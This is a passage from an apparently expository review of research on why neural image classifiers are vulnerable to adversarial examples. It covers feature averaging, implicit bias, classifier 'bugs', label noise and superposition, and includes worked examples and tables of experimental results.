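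The proof depends on two facts about training. After the first step, every adding neuron responds to every positive training example. Throughout training, the network also classifies all the examples with nearly the same confidence, so each has nearly the same influence on the weights. A ReLU neuron's slope is 1 for any input that activates it, however strongly, so each step adds all the positive examples to the neuron's weights in nearly equal amounts, producing their average.

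#### An example with two clusters per class

Let the centres have length 1 and lie along four coordinate axes. The positive class has clusters at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the negative class has clusters at (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A network that averages computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄).

The input (1, 0, 0, 0) scores +1. If the attacker lowers x₁ and x₂ by 0.25 each and raises x₃ and x₄ by 0.25 each, the score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This perturbation has a length of 0.5, and a slightly longer one in the same direction changes the label.

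Now give each cluster its own neuron with a threshold of 0.25:

ReLU(x₁ − 0.25) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.25) − ReLU(x₃ − 0.25) − ReLU(x₄ − 0.25).

Lowering x₂ has no effect, and neither does raising x₃ until it passes 0.25. The smallest successful attack lowers x₁ to 0.5 and raises x₃ to 0.5, a change of length 0.71. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can require a larger change for all the clusters.

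It's tempting to conclude that separate neurons are enough, but the threshold is essential. The table shows the perturbation length at which each kind of network fails, with half of the clusters in each class:

| Clusters K | One average per class | One neuron per cluster, no threshold | One neuron per cluster, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
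| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Without thresholds, the attacker can raise every coordinate of the opposite class a little, and the network adds up these small increases just as an average would. The network must therefore both separate the features and ignore weak matches, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

### Why gradient descent does without thresholds

A threshold has a cost that gradient descent tends to avoid. Earlier work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, had shown where long training leads in networks of this kind. Once the network fits the training data, its weights converge in direction to a solution of the following problem:

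minimise the total squared weights, subject to a score of at least 1 for the correct class on every training example.

The weights only need to satisfy the problem's first-order (KKT) conditions, so they may not be the best solution. The result applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

For a linear classifier, solving this problem gives the boundary furthest from the data, which is also the most robust one against L2 attacks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that for ReLU networks the same preference can have the opposite effect. In their example, there are d training examples, each of length √d and each along its own axis. They compare two networks with one neuron per example. With d = 10,000, the networks have these properties:

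| | Network with thresholds | Network without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each neuron's weights | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0 |
| Score for the correct class | 1 | 1 |
| Perturbation length that changes the label | at least 50 | 2.8 |

The fragile network is a much better solution to the minimisation problem because it reaches the same score with smaller weights and no thresholds, and thresholds count towards the total squared weights. Each example has length 100, so the perturbation that fools this network is less than 3% as long as the input.

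Vardi and colleagues then prove more generally that if the training examples are nearly perpendicular and there aren't too many of them, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions is vulnerable to small perturbations, whatever its width or starting weights. A single perturbation, added to examples of one class and subtracted from examples of the other, changes the network's prediction for every training example.

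The theorem allows only around √d examples for random data in d dimensions, so it doesn't apply to large datasets. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, the researchers trained on as many as d^1.5 random examples, far more than the theorem allows. A single small perturbation still changed the label of every example with a score close to the minimum, and these examples made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

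That work concerns attacks on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs by using clustered data, which can have many more examples than dimensions. It proves that the same solutions classify almost all new inputs correctly, even when the network has far more weights than it needs. But a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/K) fools these networks on almost every new input. A network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8 exists, but training doesn't find it. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the perturbation depends only on the data, so it transfers between all networks trained this way.

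A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be much more robust on tight clusters, so a classifier can fit the data without being fragile.

Frei and colleagues describe the eventual outcome of training without specifying what each neuron learns. Li and colleagues identify the weights after a finite number of steps, but their result requires small starting weights. In their experiments with K = 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, neurons learned averages only when both the learning rate and the starting weights were small. The largest standard deviation they tried for the starting weights was 0.001, whereas a common scheme for ReLU networks would use about 0.026 for 3,072 inputs. Ordinary networks may therefore not learn such exact averages, though Frei and colleagues' result implies that they can still become fragile after enough training.

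The choice of optimiser also affects the boundary a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On data made of Gaussian clusters, a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learned a linear boundary unnecessarily close to the data, while one trained with Adam learned a non-linear boundary closer to the best possible one.

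### Making the neurons specialise

If averaging arises because ReLU treats weak and strong matches alike, another activation function might prevent it. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses one that raises each neuron's match to a power p and divides the result by the length of the neuron's weight vector to the power p − 1. When p = 1, this function is ordinary ReLU.

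During early training, each cluster of a neuron's own class that activates it pulls its weights towards that cluster's centre. The strength of the pull is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two, raised to the power p − 1. Take a neuron whose cosines with two centres are 0.8 and 0.6:

- With p = 1, both centres pull equally. The neuron moves towards the midpoint between them.
- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which is already the ratio in the weights, so the direction doesn't change.
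- With p = 3, the pulls are 0.64 and 0.36. The neuron moves towards the first centre and its lead grows.

The higher power also shrinks weak matches, so an attacker gains little by raising many of them. A match of 0.1, for example, becomes 0.001 when cubed. Min and Vidal prove that, for centres of length 1, a network with one neuron per cluster and a power of 2 or more withstands perturbations of length up to about 0.71, whatever the number of clusters K. The averaging network fails at about 1/√K.

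In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured but did not prove that training leads to these two networks, and their experiments supported the conjecture. On data with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, a ReLU network learned the two class averages, while a network with p = 3 learned all ten centres and was much more robust. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part of the conjecture for a network with fixed output weights. Min and Vidal's 2025 paper proved that training finds a nearly optimal robust classifier when the clusters are orthonormal and the power p is above 2.

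Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, so each class contained five digits. Higher powers made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal measured robustness with one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack, which on its own can miss successful attacks.

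#### Training with more detailed labels

Li and colleagues keep the ReLU neurons but change the labels. They train the network to predict the cluster, then add up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. They prove that each neuron then learns a single centre and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible order. The softmax formula replaces the threshold by making low-scoring clusters almost irrelevant.

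More detailed labels don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly, but each of its neurons combines one cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in that cluster's class. This network is as fragile as the averaging network. The detailed labels help because gradient descent happens to find the separated solution rather than this one.

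They tested the idea on three datasets: artificial data with ten clusters, handwritten digits split into even and odd, and CIFAR-10 with its first five classes merged into one and its last five into another. For each, they trained one network on the two merged labels and another on all ten, then compared them on the two-class task under L2 PGD attacks. The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on all three datasets as the attack budget grew. On the artificial data, increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not stop a two-label network from averaging features.

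In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for averaging inside a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network and trained only the end of the network. When they merged the ten classes into two labels of five classes each, each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards all five classes in a label, but with the original ten labels they pointed mainly towards one class. The ResNet had already learned its features from CIFAR-10, so the experiment shows averaging only in the last layers and doesn't show that networks average patterns in the pixels.

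Adversarial training also separated the features on the artificial data, but less completely than training with ten labels did. The adversarially trained network was slightly less robust than the ten-label network, even though it had trained against attacks and the other had not. Half the distance between two centres is 39, and the network performed best when trained with an L2 budget close to that, at 40.

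Detailed labels have a limited benefit on photographs. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels, but their robust accuracy at 8/255 is about zero. Feature averaging could still explain this if each class contains many clusters, such as different breeds and poses of cats, that the network averages, but these experiments don't test that possibility.

### Fragile weights without a fragile direction in the data

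In Li and Li's account, the fragile part of a neuron's weights is v, a pattern that occurs in the images. If someone removed v from every training image, the network would have to learn u. In the theories in this section, there is no comparable pattern to remove, because the fragile part of the weights consists of the same features that a robust network needs, combined in a way that is easy to overturn.

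This fragile part need not be of much use for classification either. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the noise can be longer than the rest of the input. If it is three times as long, the label direction on its own gives the right label only about 60% of the time, by a rough calculation that treats its dot product with the input as normally distributed. A neuron aligned with a single feature detects that feature much more reliably at this noise level, because the noise along any one direction is only about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for a feature that is present. Gradient descent still adds the mixture, even if every neuron starts out as a pure feature.

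Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness so that even a direction that is right 60% of the time qualifies. Without noise, the label direction is a perfect classifier, and so is the average of the centres when the clusters are tight. Li and colleagues therefore describe their averages as non-robust features that the network creates from more robust ones. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that the relabelled adversarial dataset works by adding dense mixtures to the training images. If so, a new network could learn from those images even though the original ones contain no separate fragile pattern.

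Both theories predict that all standard networks trained on the same data share a vulnerable direction. The evidence that such networks often share few vulnerabilities therefore counts against both theories, and also against Li and Li's explanation of transfer.

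## The view that many adversarial examples are defects of the classifier

If the explanations so far are right, networks trained on the same data should share weaknesses. But a network could also have flaws of its own, such as irregularities in its decision boundary that correspond to nothing in the images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to find adversarial examples that come from such flaws.

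### Perturbations that fool only one network

An ordinary attack can exploit real patterns in the data by accident. If it pushes a photograph of a dog towards "aeroplane", following the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Other networks have also learned to associate blue with aeroplanes, so the perturbation may fool them too.

To avoid this, Nakkiran added a second goal to the attack. It minimises

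L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the correct label and the fᵢ are other networks trained for the same task. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other networks on the right one.

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used ten more, each with fresh starting weights, as the other networks. The last column of the table shows how often the perturbations also produced the target class in a new ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack:

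| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

So at these budgets nearly every image has an adversarial example that is peculiar to one network. That alone doesn't show that the perturbation matches nothing real, because f might have learned a genuine pattern that the others missed. Nakkiran therefore repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trains on perturbed images labelled with the next class in the list:

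| Perturbations in the training images | Test images assigned to their true class | Test images assigned to the next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned from their visible content, so it put most photographs in the class after the correct one and scored well below the 10% expected from guessing.

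However, the second term of the attack may strengthen the fragile patterns of the original class. Both these and the robust patterns would then carry the wrong label, and the new network would fail the test whatever else the perturbation contained. Choosing target classes at random avoids this problem, because the original class is then unrelated to the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also reports this version, in which the new network scored 11.3% with Nakkiran's attack and 62.0% with ordinary PGD. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

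Nakkiran does not deny that ordinary attacks exploit useful patterns. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nakkiran was at first sceptical of the original relabelling result but found it easy to reproduce. It is less clear how much a new network relies on the fragile patterns. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their network learned more from the fragile patterns than from the robust features. Nakkiran's L2 figures for PGD agree with this, but the L-infinity figures suggest the opposite.

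### Weights that the images never touch

One possible source of such flaws is the random starting weights. Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images. If all the images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting values. This part has no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can change the neuron's output by adding a perturbation in its direction.

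*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that these networks have small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to all the data, under assumptions that include the data lying in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Such perturbations would probably not transfer between networks, because each network starts from different random weights. Photographs fit the subspace assumption only approximately, since most but not all of the variation in CIFAR-10 lies in a much smaller subspace.

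*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) tested a similar idea on trained image networks. It split each perturbation into a part along the surface on which natural images approximately lie and a part pointing away from it, and found that the second part had nearly all the effect on the classifier. This is consistent with the view that adversarial examples are defects, but it doesn't rule out fragile features. In the two-cloud model of Ilyas and colleagues, the fragile feature is a direction in which the data vary little, and an approximate surface could easily leave out such a direction even if the direction predicts the class.

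### The black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and starts as all white (every value +1) or all black (every value −1). Nakkiran then adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every value and mislabels 10% of the images.

A classifier that checks whether the average value is positive is robust to any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.9, because every value in a white image stays above zero. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. Training for only one pass through the data gave a robust network.

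The task needs both wrong labels and pixel noise. Without wrong labels, the simple rule would fit every image and there would be nothing to memorise. Without pixel noise, the white images would all be identical, and no classifier could give them different labels. With both, the network can recognise each wrongly labelled image by its unique noise pattern.

A linear classifier shows why this is so costly. Let n be the noise pattern of one wrongly labelled white image, shifted so that its values average zero. To memorise the wrong label, we can change the score from the average of x to

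s(x) = average of x − (n · x) / (n · n).

For the memorised image, the second term is 1, which lowers the score from about 1 to about 0, and a slightly larger term would make it negative. For any other white image, the noise is unrelated to n and the score typically moves by only 0.02, so accuracy on new images doesn't fall. But an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of n lowers the score by about 15ε, so an ε of about 0.07 now changes the label. If we memorise a hundred images this way, an ε of about 0.007 is enough, while the scores of new images still typically move by only 0.18.

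Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, varied pixel noise and label noise in a similar task. They made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 and flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, their network could not memorise the wrong labels, and it remained robust. With much more pixel noise, it fitted all the wrong labels, and for a range of label-noise rates its test error stayed near zero while its error under attack jumped. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to wrongly labelled training images.

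### What wrong labels can and cannot explain

Memorising wrong labels doesn't have to make a classifier this fragile. In the squares task, a new white image differs from even the nearest wrongly labelled white one by about 0.19 in at least one value. A classifier could therefore make an exception in a tiny region around each wrongly labelled image and classify everything else correctly. The ResNet did not do this, since a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to fool it.

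Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that, given enough data, any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels is vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs. But for handwritten digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the result could require around 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, while networks already show the effect with 50,000. They also construct a task in which a classifier can fit a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust to almost every attack. So with realistic amounts of data, the fragility must come partly from how networks fit the labels.

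Among accounts that place the cause in the data, the squares task is a counterexample only to the strong claim that adversarial examples require a predictive but fragile pattern. It doesn't contradict the broader claim that the data matter, because the wrong labels are part of the training data too. Engstrom and colleagues count the example in favour of their view that the dataset matters, because standard networks stay robust on the squares when there is no label noise or overfitting. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, whereas correct labels or a shorter training run would make both possible in the squares task.

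Wrong labels seem to explain little of why small perturbations fool classifiers of photographs. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the original labels, although random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. The annotators tended to mislabel unusual images, where a wrong label affects few other images. Even networks trained on the original labels are extremely fragile, and Sanyal and colleagues agree that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make them robust.

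### Is the definition of a non-robust feature empty?

The claim that the squares contain no non-robust features depends on how "non-robust feature" is defined. Nakkiran rejects the definition given by Ilyas and colleagues as vacuous. Under that definition, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same value on every image that can occur, so every dataset has non-robust features.

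For example, a feature of the squares could be +1 when every value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and −1 when every value lies between −1.1 and −0.9. For all other images, it would be −1 if the image is mostly white and +1 if it is mostly black. This feature correctly identifies the colour of every square. But among 3,072 values, at least one is almost certain to lie within 0.001 of the edge of its range, so an attacker can reverse the feature by moving that value out of the range. The feature is useful and non-robust by the formal definition, even though the black and white squares are still far apart.

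Nakkiran's objection goes further than Goh's because it applies to any dataset, whereas Goh's contaminated feature needs a fragile, useless coordinate in the data. If every dataset has non-robust features under the definition, we learn nothing about CIFAR-10 by finding them there.

As in the reply to Goh, the relabelling experiment rules out the artificial feature, because an attack on it would leave a white square white but give it the label "black". But the experiment's result may depend on which network one trains. Nakkiran wanted a definition that depends only on the data, but knew of no satisfactory one.

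Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful features are partly responsible for adversarial examples. Nakkiran's broader reading was understandable, since the abstract of the Ilyas paper states that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to" non-robust features. The revised version has a footnote citing Nakkiran's construction as a case that involves no such feature. Both sides thus accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and the remaining question is how common each is.

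### Sorting adversarial examples into two kinds

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates the proportions by checking how other networks respond to each adversarial example:

1. Attack a network with 100 steps of PGD and keep the perturbed images that change its answer.
2. Train four more copies of the network from different starting weights, and average the probabilities they give to each class.
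3. Measure how far these averages move between the original image and the perturbed one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
4. Divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved.

A score of 1 means that the perturbation affects the four copies as much as the difference between, for example, a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means that it barely affects them, so the example counts as an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly.

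| L-infinity budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs thus account for many of the adversarial examples found with very small perturbations, and shared features become the main source as the budget grows. The shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For the standard network at 1/255, lowering the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share from 64.3% to 23.1%. The high shares for the adversarially trained network are also based on fewer successful attacks, since it still classified 78.8% of the images correctly at 5/255.

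Nakkiran's attack found a bug for almost every image at 8/255, so the 0.2% does not mean that bugs disappear at that budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, so when the budget allows, it will usually change the shared features too, even if a bug would have been enough. The table describes the adversarial examples PGD produces, which can differ a lot from those the network is vulnerable to.

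Two other results support the distinction. Applying the small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes used in training returned 85.7% of the images made with Nakkiran's attack to their correct label, but 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept their target label. SAM reduced the share of bugs, but the average L-infinity perturbation needed to disturb the shared features stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

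The method assumes that copies of a network learn nearly the same features from different starting weights. If one copy learns a real pattern that the others miss, the method will count an attack on that pattern as a bug. The researchers think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

### Patterns that are neither noise nor facts about objects

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the choice between defects and real features leaves out a third possibility. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he suggests that some non-robust features may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument used to study it.

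A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good guide to where the light source was, so it isn't random noise. But nobody standing in the scene would have seen it, and its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. Buckner also gives a personal example, a German forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. The migraine's shimmering pattern predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't part of it.

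If Buckner is right, the relabelling experiment cannot settle whether non-robust features are "real", because it tests only whether they predict the class, and artefacts can do that too. But a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most humans. Buckner also admits that what counts as an artefact depends on our purposes, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

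Buckner proposes to classify non-robust features by how they arise, starting with Goh's distinction between those that are sums of many weak features and those that are contaminated. Another test is to check whether the same feature appears with many different learning methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear with the others. For scientific uses, one can also check whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world.

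The averages in the theory of Li and colleagues are good candidates for artefacts, since they predict the class but exist only because of how gradient descent learns. Comparing methods may not reveal such an artefact if every network in the comparison learns by gradient descent, because all of them may produce the same average.

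## The view that vulnerability comes from features sharing the same dimensions

Networks may also be fragile because they represent more features than they have dimensions. The output of a layer with 512 neurons is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that a stronger feature moves the output further along its direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, changing one feature doesn't affect the readings of the others, but the space can hold only 512 perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by using directions that aren't all perpendicular. Activating one feature then changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

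### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: fur in the direction (1, 0), wheels in the direction (0, 1), and beak in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The layer's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the output by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. It discards any reading below 0.75.

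| Features in the input | Layer output | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Beak reading | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | Fur |
| Beak | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | Beak |
| Fur and wheels | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | All three |
| Fur and wheels, at 0.71 each | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | Beak |

When only one feature is present at full strength, the threshold filters out the interference. When fur and wheels occur together, the network wrongly detects a beak. If each occurs independently in 1% of images, this error happens in one image in 10,000, which is rare enough to make representing a third feature worthwhile. If each occurred in half of all images, the error would happen in one image in four. Superposition therefore causes few errors only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

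In the last row, an attacker raises fur and wheels from 0 to 0.71. This produces exactly the same output as a real beak, so no later layer can distinguish the two.

A change of 0.71 isn't small, but the necessary change shrinks as more features overlap. For example, 100 features could each have their own dimension, while a 101st has a direction with 0.1 in every coordinate. If the 100 features always occur at full strength, eight must occur together before the 101st passes the threshold by mistake. If each occurs in 1% of images, this happens in about one image in 120,000. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 produces the same output as the 101st feature at full strength. The attacker controls pixels rather than features, but the earlier layers turn small changes in pixels into small changes in many features.

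More generally, suppose k features have directions of length 1 that cover n dimensions evenly. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a total L2 length of ε can move a single reading by up to ε × √(k/n). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 2.2 times the effect possible without overlap. If the attacker can instead change every feature by ε, the factor can reach about 21.

### When training produces overlap

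*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to find out when they let features overlap. The input x is a list of feature strengths. The network compresses it to a shorter list and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, and negative values of b act as thresholds. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

One network received five features of differing importance but had only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

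Vulnerability to L2 attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. More training data would not necessarily reduce it, because having features share dimensions can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

### Changing superposition to change robustness

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, to test whether superposition causes vulnerability. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, from every input to one in ten. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions. Since a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1, this is roughly the number of features per dimension. The attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, with an L2 length of 10% of the average input's.

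As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis also tried the weaker attacks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which target one output feature at a time. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with these attacks.

The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored their features as antipodal (opposite) pairs. The amount of overlap doesn't explain this, because the formula above gives a factor of 1.41 for any even arrangement with two features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are safer than others. One difference is that, in an antipodal pair, a positive amount of one feature can only lower the reading of the other, and ReLU removes negative readings.

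Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, so the networks in this comparison differ in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their view, because sparse inputs leave fewer active outputs for an attacker to change.

Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reproduced the drop in features per dimension in networks of the same size. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. But robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would predict, so adversarial training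 must also change something that this number doesn't capture.

### Signs of superposition in a real classifier

Nobody can directly count the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Overlapping features should make the output harder to rebuild.

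Gorton and Lewis compared a standard ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, with three adversarially trained ones. When allowed the same number of features per image, autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the outputs of robust networks might instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if their features overlapped just as much.

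They also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last of the network's four stages, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 under the fast gradient sign method and 351 under PGD. If attacks exploit interference, they should activate more features. But the autoencoders had learned from ordinary images, so an unfamiliar image might activate more features for other reasons. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate these explanations.

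Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. Their results on ResNet-18 therefore show only that adversarial training changes something that may reflect superposition.

### Predicting the attack from the arrangement

The toy networks rebuild their inputs, so they have no classes for an attacker to confuse. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task instead. Each input contains one or more numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes the class scores. Because the label follows a simple rule, the researchers could recompute it after each perturbation and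 count only the cases where the network's answer was wrong for the perturbed input.

They show that the strongest L2 attack from class s to class t changes each input number in proportion to

v · (w_t − w_s),

where v is the number's direction in the hidden layer and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. In the three-feature example, treat fur, wheels and beak as evidence for cat, truck and bird. For an attack from cat to truck, w_t − w_s is (−1, 1). The attacker lowers fur by 1 unit, raises wheels by 1 unit and leaves beak alone. If the network had stored beak in the direction (0.71, −0.71) instead, the best attack would lower beak by 1.41 units, more than it changes either of the other two. The attack would then depend mostly on evidence for birds, even though neither class is a bird.

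PGD found almost exactly these perturbations. Their cosine similarity with the predicted direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is also the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD roughly follows. Square Attack is a more independent check because it uses no gradients, and the perturbations it found had a similarity of 0.55 with the prediction for the largest of these networks.

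The packing of the classes strongly affected robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

| Size of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't explain most of the drop. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no genuine adversarial example, because any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

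### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data determine how similar the arrangements are. Features that often occur together would often interfere if their directions overlapped, so training keeps those directions apart. If the features are independent, many arrangements work equally well and each network learns a different one.

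They tested this by training networks from different starting weights on data with three kinds of correlation. The similarity figures are for networks with six classes in two dimensions:

| Pattern in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.18 | 5% |
| Features that occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Every feature tends to occur with its neighbours in a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

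Superposition is compatible with both strong and weak transfer of adversarial examples between networks, unlike theories in which all standard networks share a fragile direction. Researchers can therefore use transfer to test it only if they first measure how the networks arrange their features.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score, and compared this with how much the class's direction overlapped with that of the attack. They left out the original class and the class the network chose after the attack, since those two classes would match automatically.

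On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 with ten dimensions. When an attack made the network classify a truck as a car, for example, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. Different training runs produced similar arrangements, with visually similar classes such as cats and dogs close together.

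The correlation shows that overlap determines which other classes an attack affects, but not that overlap makes the attack succeed. Robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 is more informative here:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

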